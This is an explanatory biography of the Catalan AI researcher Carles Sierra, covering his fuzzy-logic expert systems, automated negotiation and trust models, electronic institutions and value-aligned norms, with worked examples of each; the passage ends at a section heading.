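# Carles Sierra: a career in artificial intelligence research, from expert systems to directing the IIIA-CSIC in Barcelona

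## Education in Barcelona and the MILORD expert systems, 1984 to 1995

Carles Sierra is a Catalan computer scientist who has worked on artificial intelligence since the mid-1980s. He is a research professor at the Spanish National Research Council (CSIC) and has directed its Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (IIIA) in Bellaterra, near Barcelona, since 2019.

Most of Sierra's work concerns agents, which are programs that pursue goals and act on their own on behalf of a user or organisation, for instance by bidding in an auction. In a multi-agent system, several agents interact by trading, negotiating or cooperating. Before turning to agents, Sierra worked in an older branch of the field, spending roughly his first ten years as a researcher building expert systems, mostly for physicians. An expert system is a program that reaches specialist conclusions by applying rules taken from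 human experts. Medical rules are seldom certain, so he and his colleagues wrote theirs in fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree instead of only true or false.

### From Barcelona to Blanes and Bellaterra

According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2022), Sierra took his degree in 1986 and his doctorate in 1989 at the Barcelona faculty of informatics of the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya, with Ramon López de Màntaras as his doctoral supervisor. In 1984, while still a student, Sierra presented a paper on knowledge representation with López de Màntaras and Ulises Cortés at a seminar in Mallorca. A year later the three published work with Alfredo Villar on programs that reason with fuzzy rules. Sierra also worked on an interpreter for the faculty's own version of LISP, then a standard programming language in artificial intelligence. In 1986 a book on LISP won him his first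 prize, from the publisher Boixareu.

López de Màntaras was meanwhile setting up a research group outside the university. Revista IDEES's *AI in Catalonia a promising ecosystem* credits him as the main force behind the artificial intelligence department at the Centre for Advanced Studies, a CSIC centre in Blanes. The group began work in 1985, and Sierra dates his own research from that year. In the welcome to IIIA-CSIC's *Annual Report 2020* (2021), he remembered it as "a tiny group of researchers". Standard Eléctrica gave the group an industrial contract almost at once, for methods of handling uncertain knowledge.

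The group became the IIIA in 1994 and moved from Blanes to the campus of the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona in Bellaterra. IIIA-CSIC's *Message from the Director* dates the move to 1994, while *MILORD II* (Puyol i Gruart, 1995), a doctoral thesis from inside the group, dates it to October 1995.

Sierra worked at Blanes as a specialised graduate from January 1987 to the end of 1989, the three years of his doctorate. He then rose through three grades of CSIC scientist: *colaborador científico* from January 1990, *investigador científico* from August 2000 and *profesor de investigación*, or research professor, from 29 May 2003. He has spent his whole career at CSIC, apart from a year in London and a series of stays in Sydney.

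### MILORD: certainty in words

The Blanes group worked on a tool called MILORD from 1985 and had finished a first version by 1989. MILORD was an expert system shell, a program that applies rules supplied by a specialist in some field. Sierra wrote his thesis on it, under a Catalan title that translates as "MILORD: multi-level architecture for expert systems in classification". Classification here means finding the right answer in a known, finite list, as in much medical diagnosis.

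The difficulty was how to represent uncertainty. A physician will readily say that a symptom makes a viral infection "almost impossible", but will be reluctant to say whether that means 4 per cent or 9. Puyol i Gruart, who wrote MILORD's successor, gives the group's arguments against using probabilities. Experts base their numbers on personal impressions rather than statistics, and cannot make them as precise as the calculation requires. Probability also doesn't express vague predicates such as "tall" well. Bayesian networks, the most rigorous probabilistic method of the time, required a lot of computation.

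MILORD therefore let experts state certainty in words of their own choosing. The machinery behind the words works in four steps.

1. The expert lists the words in order. One list that the group used later runs: impossible, almost impossible, slightly possible, moderately possible, possible, quite possible, very possible, almost definite, definite.
2. The expert ties each word to a fuzzy set, a set to which a number can belong partly. On a scale from 0 to 1, "quite possible" might fit every number from 0.6 to 0.7 fully, and fit less and less well on either side until the fit reaches zero at 0.5 and at 0.8. Drawn as a graph, this makes a trapezoid, which four numbers define.
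3. From the trapezoids MILORD computes tables for "and", for "or" and for the step from a rule's conditions to its conclusion. With nine words, the table for "and" has 81 entries.
4. The result of such a calculation is a new fuzzy set, which may match none of the words on the list. MILORD replaces it with a word that approximates it. Godo, López de Mántaras and colleagues (1988), a group that included Sierra, point out that this keeps the calculus closed: words go in, and only words from the same list come out, however long the chain of rules.

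Two invented rules, much simpler than anything in a real medical system, show the effect:

- If the fever began suddenly and the patient has chest pain, then a bacterial cause is *very possible*.
- If the cause is bacterial and the sputum is rust-coloured, then pneumococcus is *almost definite*.

Suppose a physician enters sudden fever as definite, chest pain as quite possible and rust-coloured sputum as possible. Suppose also that "and" takes the less certain of two terms, and that a conclusion can be no more certain than the rule that produces it. Fever and chest pain together are then quite possible. The rule about bacteria is very possible, so a bacterial cause remains quite possible. Combining this with the sputum lowers the certainty to possible. The pneumococcus rule is nearly certain but cannot raise that level, so pneumococcus is possible.

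Taking the lower word makes a conclusion only as certain as the least certain step in the chain. This is easy to follow but rather crude, since the conclusion stays the same even if the physician becomes certain about the chest pain. An operator closer to multiplication would let each doubtful step lower the certainty of the conclusion. The designers left the choice of operator open. *A fuzzy logic approach to the management of linguistically expressed uncertainty* (Lopez de Mantaras, Meseguer and colleagues, 1988) describes three calculi, each with its own model of "and", "or" and implication.

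Each word's trapezoid is defined by four numbers, so an expert with nine words chooses 36 numbers once, at the start, and can then write hundreds of rules without choosing any more. A defender of probability could still object that these numbers are just as much personal impressions as the percentages they replace. Puyol i Gruart concedes that the numerical representation of the words remained a problem in MILORD.

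"Multi-level" in the thesis title refers to the separation between knowledge of the subject and knowledge of how to use it. Ordinary rules link symptoms to diseases. Meta-rules, which are rules about rules, guide the search. They can exclude a whole group of questions as irrelevant to the case or determine which hypothesis to pursue next. A physician could therefore change the strategy of a consultation without changing the medical knowledge it used.

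### PNEUMON-IA and its validation

The main application of MILORD was PNEUMON-IA, a system for pneumonia that patients catch outside hospital. It took the diagnosis of pneumonia as given and estimated the cause from the clinical examination, X-ray and first laboratory results available at the onset of the illness. Godo, López de Mántaras and colleagues (2001), in *Renoir, Pneumon-IA and Terap-IA*, count 22 possible causes: 15 bacterial, four viral, two fungal and one parasitic. For each cause, PNEUMON-IA returned one of eight terms for how possible it was. By the time of that description, the system had 659 rules and 92 meta-rules.

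The program was difficult to test because the cause of most pneumonia cases is never identified. Even studies that set out to identify the microorganism succeed in only about half of patients, and treatment cannot wait for the result. The researchers therefore had no set of confirmed diagnoses to check the program against.

In 1992, Albert Verdaguer, Sierra and three other colleagues published a way to avoid this problem. They gave the records of 76 patients with confirmed pneumonia to PNEUMON-IA and to five specialists who had not helped build it. The program and the specialists rated every possible cause in words. The researchers converted the words into numbers, so that each diagnosis became a row of figures, and measured the distance between rows. A cluster analysis, which groups the closest items together, placed PNEUMON-IA among the specialists.

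PNEUMON-IA was closer to some of the specialists than some specialists were to each other, and much closer to the specialist with the highest proficiency score than to the one with the lowest. In the minority of cases with a confirmed cause, it did about as well as the physicians.

This is decent evidence that the program reasoned like a competent specialist, but weaker evidence that its diagnoses were correct. Distance between diagnoses measures agreement, so a system that shared the specialists' mistakes would score well. Five physicians are also a small group to compare against, especially when they disagree among themselves as much as these did. Converting words into numbers for the comparison reintroduces an assumption about the spacing between the words. The test also used old records, so it could not show whether physicians would treat patients better with PNEUMON-IA than without it.

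The researchers counted "singular" causes, those that only one participant named for a patient. The best specialist had the fewest, and PNEUMON-IA had the most, largely because it suggested viruses more often than the physicians did. The program may have been prone to false alarms, or the physicians may have been overlooking viruses. Without laboratory confirmation, the study could not distinguish between these explanations, and a hospital would want the disagreement settled before relying on the program.

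### RENOIR, the hospitals and the prizes

RENOIR, the other large medical system built on MILORD, helped non-specialists to diagnose rheumatic diseases, which have blurred boundaries between them. It covered 37 main diagnoses. Its diagnosis matched the patient's chart in 75 per cent of 32 cases from the general hospital of Castelló. A double-blind trial with 81 cases from five hospitals then compared it with 12 physicians of varying experience, and RENOIR performed close to the best of them. Its designers had not built it primarily for patients with more than one rheumatic disease, which limited its use in a clinic.

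Sierra lists several transfers of this software. PNEUMON-IA went to the hospital of Mataró and to one in Wrocław, Poland, and RENOIR went to Castelló. The group's methods were also applied in manufacturing. IPCES, a European project that Sierra led from 1989 to 1992, produced a system for diagnosing faults in the manufacture of television tubes, which went to Philips in Eindhoven. These transfers show that institutions received the programs, but reveal little about how much anyone used them. Puyol i Gruart reports that MILORD needed a minicomputer and that the places where experts worked were often short of computing equipment, which left such systems isolated.

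In 1987 the group's paper on MILORD at the Avignon conference on expert systems won the computer maker Digital's European prize for the best artificial intelligence paper, and PNEUMON-IA won the Mundo Electrónico prize for professional electronics. In 1989 the provincial council of Barcelona chose Sierra's thesis as the best work in logic and cognitive science.

### MILORD II: modules that behave like specialists

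Experts wanted larger systems, but MILORD handled them badly. Sierra had designed a way to divide a program into modules, but the group never implemented it, and the design would have removed the divisions before the program ran. Control was also global, with one set of meta-rules governing the whole system.

The group began MILORD II in 1989, building on the modules. Puyol i Gruart wrote it as his doctoral work, with Sierra as a close adviser, and called it the natural extension of Sierra's thesis. Each module is a small expert system with its own rules and meta-rules, and it stays separate while the program runs. Puyol i Gruart compares a module to a specialist. A hierarchy of these specialists handles large problems, each answering a narrow question for the module above it.

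Each module also has its own logic. Its writer chooses an ordered list of words and defines "and" directly on them, without underlying trapezoids, which removes the earlier difficulty about numbers. When the evidence is imprecise, a module can return a range, such as "between possible and very possible". If one module grades its conclusions in five words and another in nine, conclusions passed between them must be translated. MILORD II provides a method for finding mappings between two vocabularies that translate conclusions without making the receiving module inconsistent.

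Expert systems of the period tended to reply "unknown" when a fact was missing. MILORD II instead simplifies its rules as facts arrive, a technique that Puyol i Gruart calls specialization. For example, once A is known to be true, the rule "if A and B, then C" becomes "if B, then C". If B remains unknown, the module can still report that C holds provided that B does. Another module or a physician can use this conditional answer.

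By this point the group had programs with private knowledge, private vocabularies and a means of exchanging partial results, but these were not yet agents. A module in MILORD II responds to queries from other modules or the user, the programmer sets its place in the hierarchy, and it has no goals that could conflict with another module's. Still, the design was close to one based on agents, and in his preface Puyol i Gruart describes a new version built on cooperating agents, which he tentatively calls "MilordAgents", with a question mark.

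A hospital was a natural place to try the idea, since its specialists know different things and have to consult one another. In 1996 the IIIA started SMASH, a project on multi-agent systems for hospital services. In their 2001 article, Godo and colleagues describe a plan in which artificial agents would deal with one another and with physicians, nurses and administrators, and each agent would use MILORD II to reason. Sierra dates his own research on multi-agent systems from the same year as SMASH, 1996, when he also left for twelve months in London.

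## Negotiating agents: the work with Nick Jennings and John Debenham

Sierra spent August 1996 to July 1997 on sabbatical from the IIIA as a visiting researcher at Queen Mary and Westfield College in London, with a grant from the Spanish education ministry. He joined Nick Jennings, who was building systems of agents for industry, Simon Parsons, who worked on argument between agents, and Peyman Faratin, a doctoral student working on negotiation. Unlike the modules of MILORD II, the London group's agents could refuse a request or propose a price.

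Their main test case came from British Telecom. *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents* (Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, 1998) describes how the company prepared a quotation for a customer's network. The customer service division bought a credit check from one of several outside suppliers. The design department needed the legal department to approve its plan, since it was illegal, for example, to send unauthorised encrypted messages across France. Sometimes it also needed a survey of the customer's site. In the ADEPT project, each party had an agent that bargained over price, quality, completion time and the penalty for breaking a contract. Departments of one company mostly cooperate, while the outside suppliers compete and keep their limits and deadlines to themselves.

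### Deciding what to offer next

The group started from a model by Howard Raiffa that calculates the best deal for two parties if both disclose how they value every outcome. Competitors won't do that, and the model also didn't account for deadlines. Faratin and colleagues kept Raiffa's way of scoring a deal but gave up seeking the joint optimum, because it can't be calculated without knowing how both parties value the outcomes.

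Each agent begins with a range of acceptable values for every issue. For a buyer, the top of the price range is the most it will pay. A scoring function turns any value in the range into a number between 0 and 1, and weights that add up to 1 record how much each issue matters. The score of a whole contract is the weighted sum:

V(x) = w₁V₁(x₁) + w₂V₂(x₂) + … + wₙVₙ(xₙ)

When an offer arrives, the agent works out the counter-offer it would send next and scores both. If the incoming offer scores higher, the agent accepts it. Otherwise it sends the counter-offer, or rejects the deal if its deadline has passed. The agent can later accept the same offer it turned down early on, because its own next offer has become more generous by then.

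So everything depends on how the agent computes its next offer. A formula for this, based on time, resources or the other side's behaviour, is a negotiation decision function. The simplest ones depend on time. For a buyer bargaining over price, the offer at time *t* is:

offer = min + α(t) × (max − min)

α(t) = κ + (1 − κ) × (t / t_max)^(1/β)

Here t_max is the deadline, κ fixes the opening offer and β sets the pace of concession. For a seller, 1 − α(t) replaces α(t), so that the price falls instead of rising. Take a buyer with a range of 100 to 200, ten rounds and κ = 0:

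| Round | β = 0.2 (holding out) | β = 1 (steady) | β = 5 (conceding early) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 110 | 163.1 |
| 5 | 103.1 | 150 | 187.1 |
| 8 | 132.8 | 180 | 195.6 |
| 9 | 159.0 | 190 | 197.9 |
| 10 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

At half-time the fraction t / t_max is 0.5. With β = 0.2 the buyer raises this to the fifth power, gets about 0.03, and offers 103. With β = 5 it takes the fifth root, gets about 0.87, and offers 187. Researchers call the first kind of bargainer "Boulware" and the second "Conceder". Both end up offering 200 if there is no deal sooner, so Boulware bargaining is less tough than it sounds. Faratin and colleagues note that it presumes a narrow range, so that the last offer isn't very different from the first.

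Resource-based functions depend on how much is left of some resource other than time. A buyer can wait while many sellers are still bidding, but the pressure to settle grows as the exchange of offers gets longer. Imitative functions copy the other side's concessions. If the seller has just come down by 5 per cent, the buyer goes up by 5 per cent. This protects an agent against an opponent that accepts concessions without making any. An agent can also take a weighted average of several functions. If the time-based function gives an offer of 180, the imitative function gives 160, and the time-based function has three times the weight, the agent offers 175. The weights can change during the negotiation, for instance from imitation towards time as the deadline approaches.

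### Testing the tactics

The formulas alone don't show which tactic an agent should use, so the group tested the tactics against one another. It reduced the problem to one buyer and one seller negotiating a price, whose price ranges always overlapped so that a deal was possible. It compared nine groups of tactics, three from each family, in 200 randomly generated environments, first with long deadlines and then with short ones.

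When there was plenty of time, the best results came from agents that moved towards their limit at a roughly steady pace. Faratin and colleagues had expected the slowest conceders, known as Boulware agents, to do best. Boulware agents got good prices when they closed a deal, but they closed far fewer deals than any other type. The steady agents even did better on average than a control in which both sides honestly declared their limits and split the difference. Because the agents were negotiating only over price, any gain over an even split was the other side's loss, and the losses fell on agents that conceded early.

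Almost all the agents did worse with short deadlines. Conceders now did better than the agents that held out, but those that conceded at a steady pace still did best. Imitators were never the best, though their ranking hardly changed between the two conditions, which is an advantage when an agent knows little about the situation it is entering. Sellers that started with a high offer earned more than those that started low, but their negotiations took longer.

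Buyers at first did better than sellers, even though the set-up was symmetrical. Part of the cause was proportional imitation, since 10 per cent of a seller's high price is more money than 10 per cent of a buyer's low one. The rest came from the buyer always moving first, which the group dealt with by choosing at random who moved first.

These results depend on the mix of opponents in the tournament. Conceding at a steady pace wins when some opponents concede too soon and others hardly at all, but the ranking might be quite different in a population of Boulware agents. The group acknowledged this and listed other populations, negotiations with more parties, and mixed tactics as future work.

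### Trading one issue for another

A function that only concedes makes each of an agent's new offers worse for that agent. When several issues are open, this is often wasteful, because the two sides seldom care about them equally. For example, a customer in a hurry might gladly pay more for early delivery. By 1999 Sierra was back at the IIIA and still working with the London group. *Designing Responsive and Deliberative Automated Negotiators* (Faratin, Sierra and colleagues, 1999), which had a co-author from the telecommunications company Nortel Networks, extended the negotiation model.

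Three years later, *Using Similarity Criteria to Make Issue Trade-Offs in Automated Negotiations* (Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, 2002) gave the problem its fullest treatment. The agent keeps its own score fixed and searches all the contracts with that score for the one most similar to the other side's last offer. The opponent's preferences are unknown, but it would be content with its own offer, so a similar contract has a reasonable chance of being accepted. The group again used fuzzy logic, this time to measure the degree of similarity between contracts.

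Their example is a car dealer who offers a green car for £27,000. The customer answers with a yellow car for £21,000, delivered at once. The dealer's program then generates three contracts that are worth the same to the dealer:

- yellow, £28,132, five weeks' wait
- red, £26,568, twelve weeks' wait
- violet, £28,506, seven weeks' wait

The agent picks the yellow car. The customer gets the right colour fairly soon, but at a price further from £21,000 than before. If price is all that matters to this customer, the offer is worse than the previous one. How well the method works depends on the weights the agent uses to measure similarity, which represent a guess about the other side's priorities.

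In experiments with four issues, the researchers gave the program the opponent's true weights for those issues, only the correct order of the weights, random weights or equal weights. They also varied how many contracts the program examined. Examining more contracts helped the opponent, up to a point. Knowing the order was about as good as knowing the exact weights. Random weights did clearly worse than equal ones, so an agent that knows nothing about its opponent should assume equal weights rather than guess.

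In complete negotiations with a limit of twenty offers, the best joint result came when both agents made trade-offs for as long as they could and conceded a little only when stuck. This took 19 rounds, while some less patient pairings needed 12 to 14. Faratin and colleagues describe these as single-case results, not averages over many runs, so the ranking is suggestive at best. There is stronger support for the finding that average running time grows only in proportion to the number of issues.

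### The objection from game theory

Game theorists had been working on bargaining for decades. They could prove that a pair of strategies is in equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by switching to another, and they could design protocols in which no one gains by lying about their preferences. Sierra and his colleagues could offer no such guarantees. In the 2002 article they concede that they can neither predict nor specify equilibrium strategies, and that their agents may miss better deals.

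They defend their approach by arguing that the proofs rest on assumptions that fail in practice. Game theory typically assumes that the players' beliefs are common knowledge, or can at least be inferred by probability, and that computation takes no time or resources. But a company's agent doesn't know its rivals' limits, and a contract with a dozen issues allows too many combinations for anyone to work through every possible sequence of moves. They also argue that a proof that a solution exists doesn't give an agent the solution itself.

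This is persuasive for British Telecom's quotations, where the alternative to a workable rule of thumb was no automation at all. It is weaker for open markets, where somebody can write an agent to exploit yours. A seller who recognises an early conceder need only wait. In the example above, the buyer with β = 5 gives away 63 of its 100 in a single round. Imitation offers some protection, but the experiments paired tactics from a fixed list and included no opponent designed to exploit them. The lack of guarantees is a real drawback, and whether to accept it depends on who else is in the market.

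### Negotiation by argument

All the agents described so far exchange only offers. They cannot explain why they want something or point out a possibility the other side has overlooked. While still in London, Sierra worked on this limitation with Jennings, Parsons and Pablo Noriega, his partner in the later work on electronic institutions. In *A framework for argumentation-based negotiation*, Sierra, Jennings and colleagues (1997) proposed that agents should back their offers with reasons, which can change what the other agent believes or intends.

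Parsons, Sierra and Jennings worked out the logic in *Agents that Reason and Negotiate by Arguing* (1998). Their agents can make a proposal, criticise one, explain a position, or volunteer information such as a preference between two services. Each agent keeps its beliefs, desires and intentions in separate stores, a common design at the time. Rules connect the stores, including one that turns an intention that another agent should act into a request to that agent.

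Their example concerns two home-improvement agents. Agent A intends to hang a picture and has the picture, a hammer, a screw and a screwdriver, but no nail. Agent B intends to hang a mirror and has the mirror and a nail, but no hammer. As far as B knows, hanging a mirror takes a hammer and a nail. Both agents need B's nail, so the negotiation looks hopeless if they bargain only over the tools.

A knows that a mirror can also be hung with a screw and a screwdriver. If A explains this and hands them over, B no longer needs the nail and can give it away, so both jobs get done. This deal could not have been reached with a formula for the next offer, because B saw no value in a screw until A explained its use.

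The example rests on the generous assumptions that an agent gives away anything it has no use for and believes whatever another agent tells it. Parsons and colleagues call their theories of action and planning naive and invite readers to substitute better ones. Experiments are needed to show whether arguing helps in general, and Karunatillake, Jennings and colleagues (2009) later ran some. Their agents did better by arguing when they had imperfect knowledge, and the benefit shrank as resources became more plentiful. Arguing early in a negotiation was also more efficient than arguing late.

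### Sydney: promises and deliveries

An agent that deals with competitors cannot safely believe everything they tell it. From 2004 Sierra worked on this problem with John Debenham of the University of Technology, Sydney (UTS). TU Wien's short biography, *Carles Sierra*, lists extended stays at UTS between 2004 and 2012, and he was an adjunct professor there from May 2005 to May 2014. He has been an adjunct professor at Western Sydney University since June 2017.

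Sierra and Debenham (2005), in *An Information-Based model for Trust*, start from the observation that everything an agent says in a negotiation reveals information. An offer shows what the agent would accept, and a rejection shows what it would not. Their agent records what it has seen and uses this to estimate the probability that its opponent will accept a given deal, leave the negotiation, or keep its commitments. It does not speculate about the opponent's private aims.

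Trust comes from the last of these estimates. For every promise, the agent keeps a list of the things the other side might actually deliver, with a probability for each. If nearly all the probability sits on one outcome, the agent knows what to expect. If it is spread evenly, the promise is worth very little. Entropy, a standard measure from information theory, expresses this spread as a single number, and in simplified form the calculation is:

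trust = 1 − (entropy of the expected deliveries ÷ the largest entropy possible)

On its own, this would reward a supplier who is consistently late. Sierra and Debenham therefore count only the outcomes that the agent prefers to the promised one, and they intend a partner who regularly delivers something worse to score zero. Their second measure compares what the agent expects to receive with what it would accept.

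The probabilities change with experience, which the two illustrate with a butcher's shop. A customer disappointed by the lamb chops becomes warier of the chicken too, and the agent similarly applies a bad experience to similar contracts. A customer who stops going to the shop gradually loses any idea of how good the meat is, and in the model old beliefs also fade towards ignorance. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and the agent puts 90 per cent on the promised one. At each step it keeps nine tenths of its belief and spreads the rest evenly over the four outcomes. Without new purchases, the figure falls to 83.5 per cent, then about 78, and eventually 25, the same as for any other outcome.

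An agent can use trust to choose partners, decide how much to ask for and shorten negotiations, since it need not spell out terms that the other side always honours. Sierra and Debenham are blunter about game theory than the London papers. They call the usual calculation of expected utility a futile exercise when information is unreliable and ageing, and they think it better to ask what to do given what one actually knows.

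The article is purely theoretical, though, with no experiments. They also acknowledge a known weakness of the inference method, which is that the answer depends on how the agent divides up the possibilities, such as which price bands it uses. They partly address this by having the agents meet inside an electronic institution, a software environment that fixes which roles agents may take and what they may say, so that they all at least describe the world in the same terms.

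Later papers widened the idea. *Trust and honour in information-based agency* (2006) adds honour, the expected integrity of an agent's arguments rather than of how it carries out its commitments. Sierra and Debenham's *Information-Based Agency* (2007) brought trust, reputation and reliability into a single framework. In Debenham and Sierra's *A Map of Trust Between Trading Partners*, the agent keeps a second record, which tracks whether a partner keeps what it has learned confidential.

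Two Australian government grants paid for joint projects led by Debenham. "The Curious Negotiator" ran from 2005 to 2007. "It is all about me", on human-like trading in believable electronic markets, ran from 2008 to 2010.

### Agreement Technologies, Diplomacy and a late award

Meanwhile, Sierra was leading a much broader project in Spain, Agreement Technologies, which ran from October 2007 to December 2013 with funding from the national Consolider programme. The name refers to the methods agents use to reach and keep agreements: negotiation, argumentation, trust, norms and shared meaning. He had already worked on most of these separately. An agent in an open market needs them together, because a well-negotiated contract is of little use if the partner breaks it or understood it differently.

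He also returned to the problem of too many possible deals, which arises on an enormous scale in the board game Diplomacy. Players negotiate alliances before they all move at once, and they can break their promises. Sierra proposed "branch and bound" algorithms for such cases, which discard a whole group of options once it is clear that none can beat the best one found so far. He used these algorithms in agents that negotiate in the game.

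In 2024, the 1998 article on decision functions was one of two winners of the Influential Paper Award from IFAAMAS, the foundation behind AAMAS, the main international conference on agents (IFAAMAS, 2024). The committee counted 1,681 citations and wrote that the article underpins most current research on automated negotiation. It added that the article had already outlined the aims of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, held at AAMAS since 2010, and that recent interest in Diplomacy and the card game Hanabi had revived the subject. It credited one other work with founding the field, *Rules of Encounter* by Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin, which uses game theory to design negotiations.

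## Rules for agent societies: from the Fishmarket with Pablo Noriega to values with Nardine Osman

Negotiating agents need a place to meet and a way to ensure that winning bidders can pay. Sierra had been working on this problem since 1995, before he left for London. He took as his model the fish auction in Blanes, the harbour town where the IIIA started.

Pablo Noriega, who had helped design Mexico's public procurement system, wrote his 1997 doctoral thesis on auctions under Sierra and López de Màntaras. In *Agent Mediated Auctions* (Noriega, 1999), the book version of the thesis, he traces the idea to a conversation with Sierra and their colleague Pere Garcia. Juan Antonio Rodríguez-Aguilar and Francisco Martín wrote most of the software for the Fishmarket, an auction house for agents.

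### Selling a box of shrimp

In Blanes, as in the Fishmarket, the auctioneer starts with a high price and calls lower ones until a buyer stops the count. In *Trading Agents in Auction-based Tournaments*, Cortés and Rodríguez-Aguilar (2000) reduce the procedure to six settings: the size of each price drop, the pause between calls, the pause between rounds, the number of consecutive ties allowed, the mark-up when a round restarts, and the fine for a bid the buyer cannot cover.

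Suppose the price of a box of shrimp starts at 4,000 pesetas and drops by 50 at each call, with a reserve price of 2,500. The mark-up is 10 per cent and the fine is 20 per cent of the bid.

1. At 3,000, two buyers call at once. Neither gets the box, and the auctioneer restarts at 3,300.
2. The price falls to 3,000 again, and this time a single buyer calls. The auctioneer checks the buyer's credit, which is only 1,000. The buyer pays a fine of 600 and stays in the room, and the price goes back up to 3,300. With a credit of 500, the buyer could not have paid the fine and would have had to leave the market.
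3. At 3,100, a buyer with enough credit calls and gets the box. If nobody had called by 2,500, the auctioneer would have withdrawn it.

Ties are a bigger danger among programs than among fishmongers, because two agents with the same strategy could keep bidding at the same moment forever. After a set number of ties in a row, the auctioneer picks one of the tied buyers at random and checks that buyer's credit. If that buyer can't pay, the round starts again. This rule alone doesn't guarantee that the bidding will end, but Noriega points out that the fines do, because buyers who keep bidding without money eventually run out of credit.

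He also barred anyone from entering or leaving the room during a round of bidding, which was not the practice in Blanes. This was meant to keep the auction fair.

In his CV, Sierra calls the Fishmarket the first broker-mediated auction in Europe, and the only one at the time in which prices fell in real time. The claim is narrow, since ordinary auction websites were spreading in the same years. Universities used the software for competitions between 1997 and 2000. In one, students in Lausanne wrote buyer agents and ran them against each other.

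### Electronic institutions

Much of the Fishmarket had little to do with fish. Noriega's thesis generalised it into what the group came to call electronic institutions, the kind of environment in which Sierra and Debenham later had their trading agents meet. An electronic institution has four parts:

- **A shared language.** Every agent uses the same terms for goods, prices and roles, and the same types of message, such as an offer or a request.
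- **Scenes.** Each activity has its own protocol, a diagram of states in which only certain messages can move the scene from one state to the next. The Fishmarket had ten scenes, including admission, bidding and the credit check.
- **Links between scenes.** A buyer has to register before bidding, and collects the goods in a different scene.
- **Norms.** A norm is a rule that permits, forbids or requires an action in a society of agents. Many norms carry an obligation from one scene to another: whoever wins a box must pay for it.

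Every trader, human or software, deals with the market through a go-between program that passes on permitted messages. A message that the protocol doesn't allow at that point has no effect. The market records public commitments such as credit, purchases and unsold goods, and doesn't need information about what a buyer believes or wants. A simple script can therefore trade alongside an elaborate reasoning program, and neither owner has to reveal how their program works.

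Writing these protocols by hand is slow and error-prone. In 2002 Marc Esteva, David de la Cruz and Sierra presented ISLANDER, a graphical editor for electronic institutions. The designer draws the scenes and the links between them, and the editor checks the result for faults, such as a scene that agents can enter but never leave. From 2000 to 2003 Sierra led a Spanish project on automated trade through electronic institutions. Meanwhile, a European project led by Garcia applied agents to fish trading again.

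### Norms that agents can break

An electronic institution can enforce rules by blocking forbidden messages only when the conduct passes through its software. It can stop a buyer from bidding out of turn, but it cannot stop two buyers from fixing prices by telephone. An agent may also have good reason to break some rules, and a system that blocks every violation prevents it from doing so.

In *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, Montes and Sierra (2022) distinguish "regimented" norms, which make the forbidden action unavailable, from norms that agents can disobey at the risk of punishment. They cite a 2016 model, co-written by Noriega, that gives each norm a probability of detection, and they treat a regimented norm as the extreme case where detection is certain. That is only right if the punishment outweighs the gain from the offence, since otherwise an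 agent will break the rule and accept the punishment.

The Fishmarket already used both kinds. It ignored a message sent at the wrong moment, but it accepted a bid from a buyer without money and then imposed a fine.

### From norms to values

A market can perfectly enforce a bad rule. From 2018 the group worked on how to tell whether a rule is good, in three projects that Nardine Osman led at the IIIA. CIMBVAL dealt with values in networks that mix people and programs, AppPhil applied philosophy to the design of social network apps, and WeNet was a European project subtitled "The Internet of us".

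*Value alignment* (2021) provided the formal basis. Sierra and Osman wrote it with colleagues including Noriega, Jordi Sabater-Mir and Antoni Perelló-Moragues, and the group first presented it at a workshop of the 2019 AAMAS conference. Value alignment usually means making an AI system's goals and behaviour fit human values. The group applied the term to norms, because norms govern behaviour, and defined it as the degree to which the norms in force lead to states preferred under a given value.

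The setting is still recognisably an electronic institution: a shared online space whose state changes only through outside events and actions that comply with the rules. The model has three components:

- **States and transitions.** The world is in some state, and an action moves it to another. Receiving a salary, for example, moves a person from having *x* to having *x* plus the salary.
- **Norms change the transitions.** Under a 20 per cent income tax, the same action leads to a different state, in which the person has *x* plus 0.8 of the salary.
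- **A value is a preference between states.** For a given agent and value, Prf(s, s′) is a number from −1 to 1. It is positive if the new state s′ is better than the old state s according to that value, and negative if it is worse.

The alignment of a norm *n* with a value *v* is the average preference over all the steps of all the paths that the world can take under that norm:

Algn(n, v) = [ Σ over paths Σ over steps Prf_v(s, s′) ] ÷ [ Σ over paths (number of steps) ]

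As an invented example, take a fish market in one of three states. Purchases are *even*, *lopsided* (one buyer gets most of the fish) or a *monopoly*. For the value of equality, going from even to lopsided counts −0.3, from lopsided to monopoly −0.6, from lopsided back to even +0.3, and staying put 0. The norm is a cap on large buyers, which turns a lopsided market back into an even one. The market starts even and runs for two days:

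| Without the cap | Total | With the cap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| even → even → even | 0 | even → even → even | 0 |
| even → even → lopsided | −0.3 | even → even → lopsided | −0.3 |
| even → lopsided → monopoly | −0.9 | even → lopsided → even | 0 |

Each column has six steps. The alignment is −1.2 ÷ 6 = −0.2 without the cap and −0.3 ÷ 6 = −0.05 with it, so the cap is better aligned with equality by 0.15.

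Both figures are negative because the formula measures change, and a market that starts out even can only get worse. A society that stays in an ideal state scores zero. *Measuring Value Alignment*, by Barez and Torr at Oxford (2023), restates the model with a slightly different average and gives a driving example that shows the same effect. A car that always drives slowly stays safe, so its norm scores 0 for safety. That is still higher than the score for a norm that allows fast driving, which is below zero. Comparing norms is therefore more informative than looking at the sign of either score.

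The formula gives every path equal weight, although some are far more likely than others. The group acknowledges this and suggests using probabilities where they are known. For worlds with too many paths to list, the group averages over a random sample.

The group tried the model on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both betray. Each player gains 6 if both cooperate and 3 if both betray, while a lone traitor gains 9 and the victim nothing. The group compared no tax, a flat tax of one third, and a progressive tax that takes 3 from a gain of 6 and 5 from a gain of 9. They made the comparison under four interpretations of "equality", from a strict one to one that counts only the agent's own gain, using 20,000 sampled runs of ten games.

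On the strict reading, the progressive tax ranked best whenever one player always made the same move and the other chose at random. When both chose at random, no norm was better than another, since the players' gains evened out anyway. On the selfish reading, a tax never ranked above having no tax.

As a side effect of the progressive tax, however, two players who cooperate take home 3 each, the same as if they had betrayed each other, because the revenue leaves the game. The strict measure of equality doesn't reflect that loss. The test also couldn't show how players respond to a tax, because none of them chose moves based on the payoff.

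### Searching for the best norms

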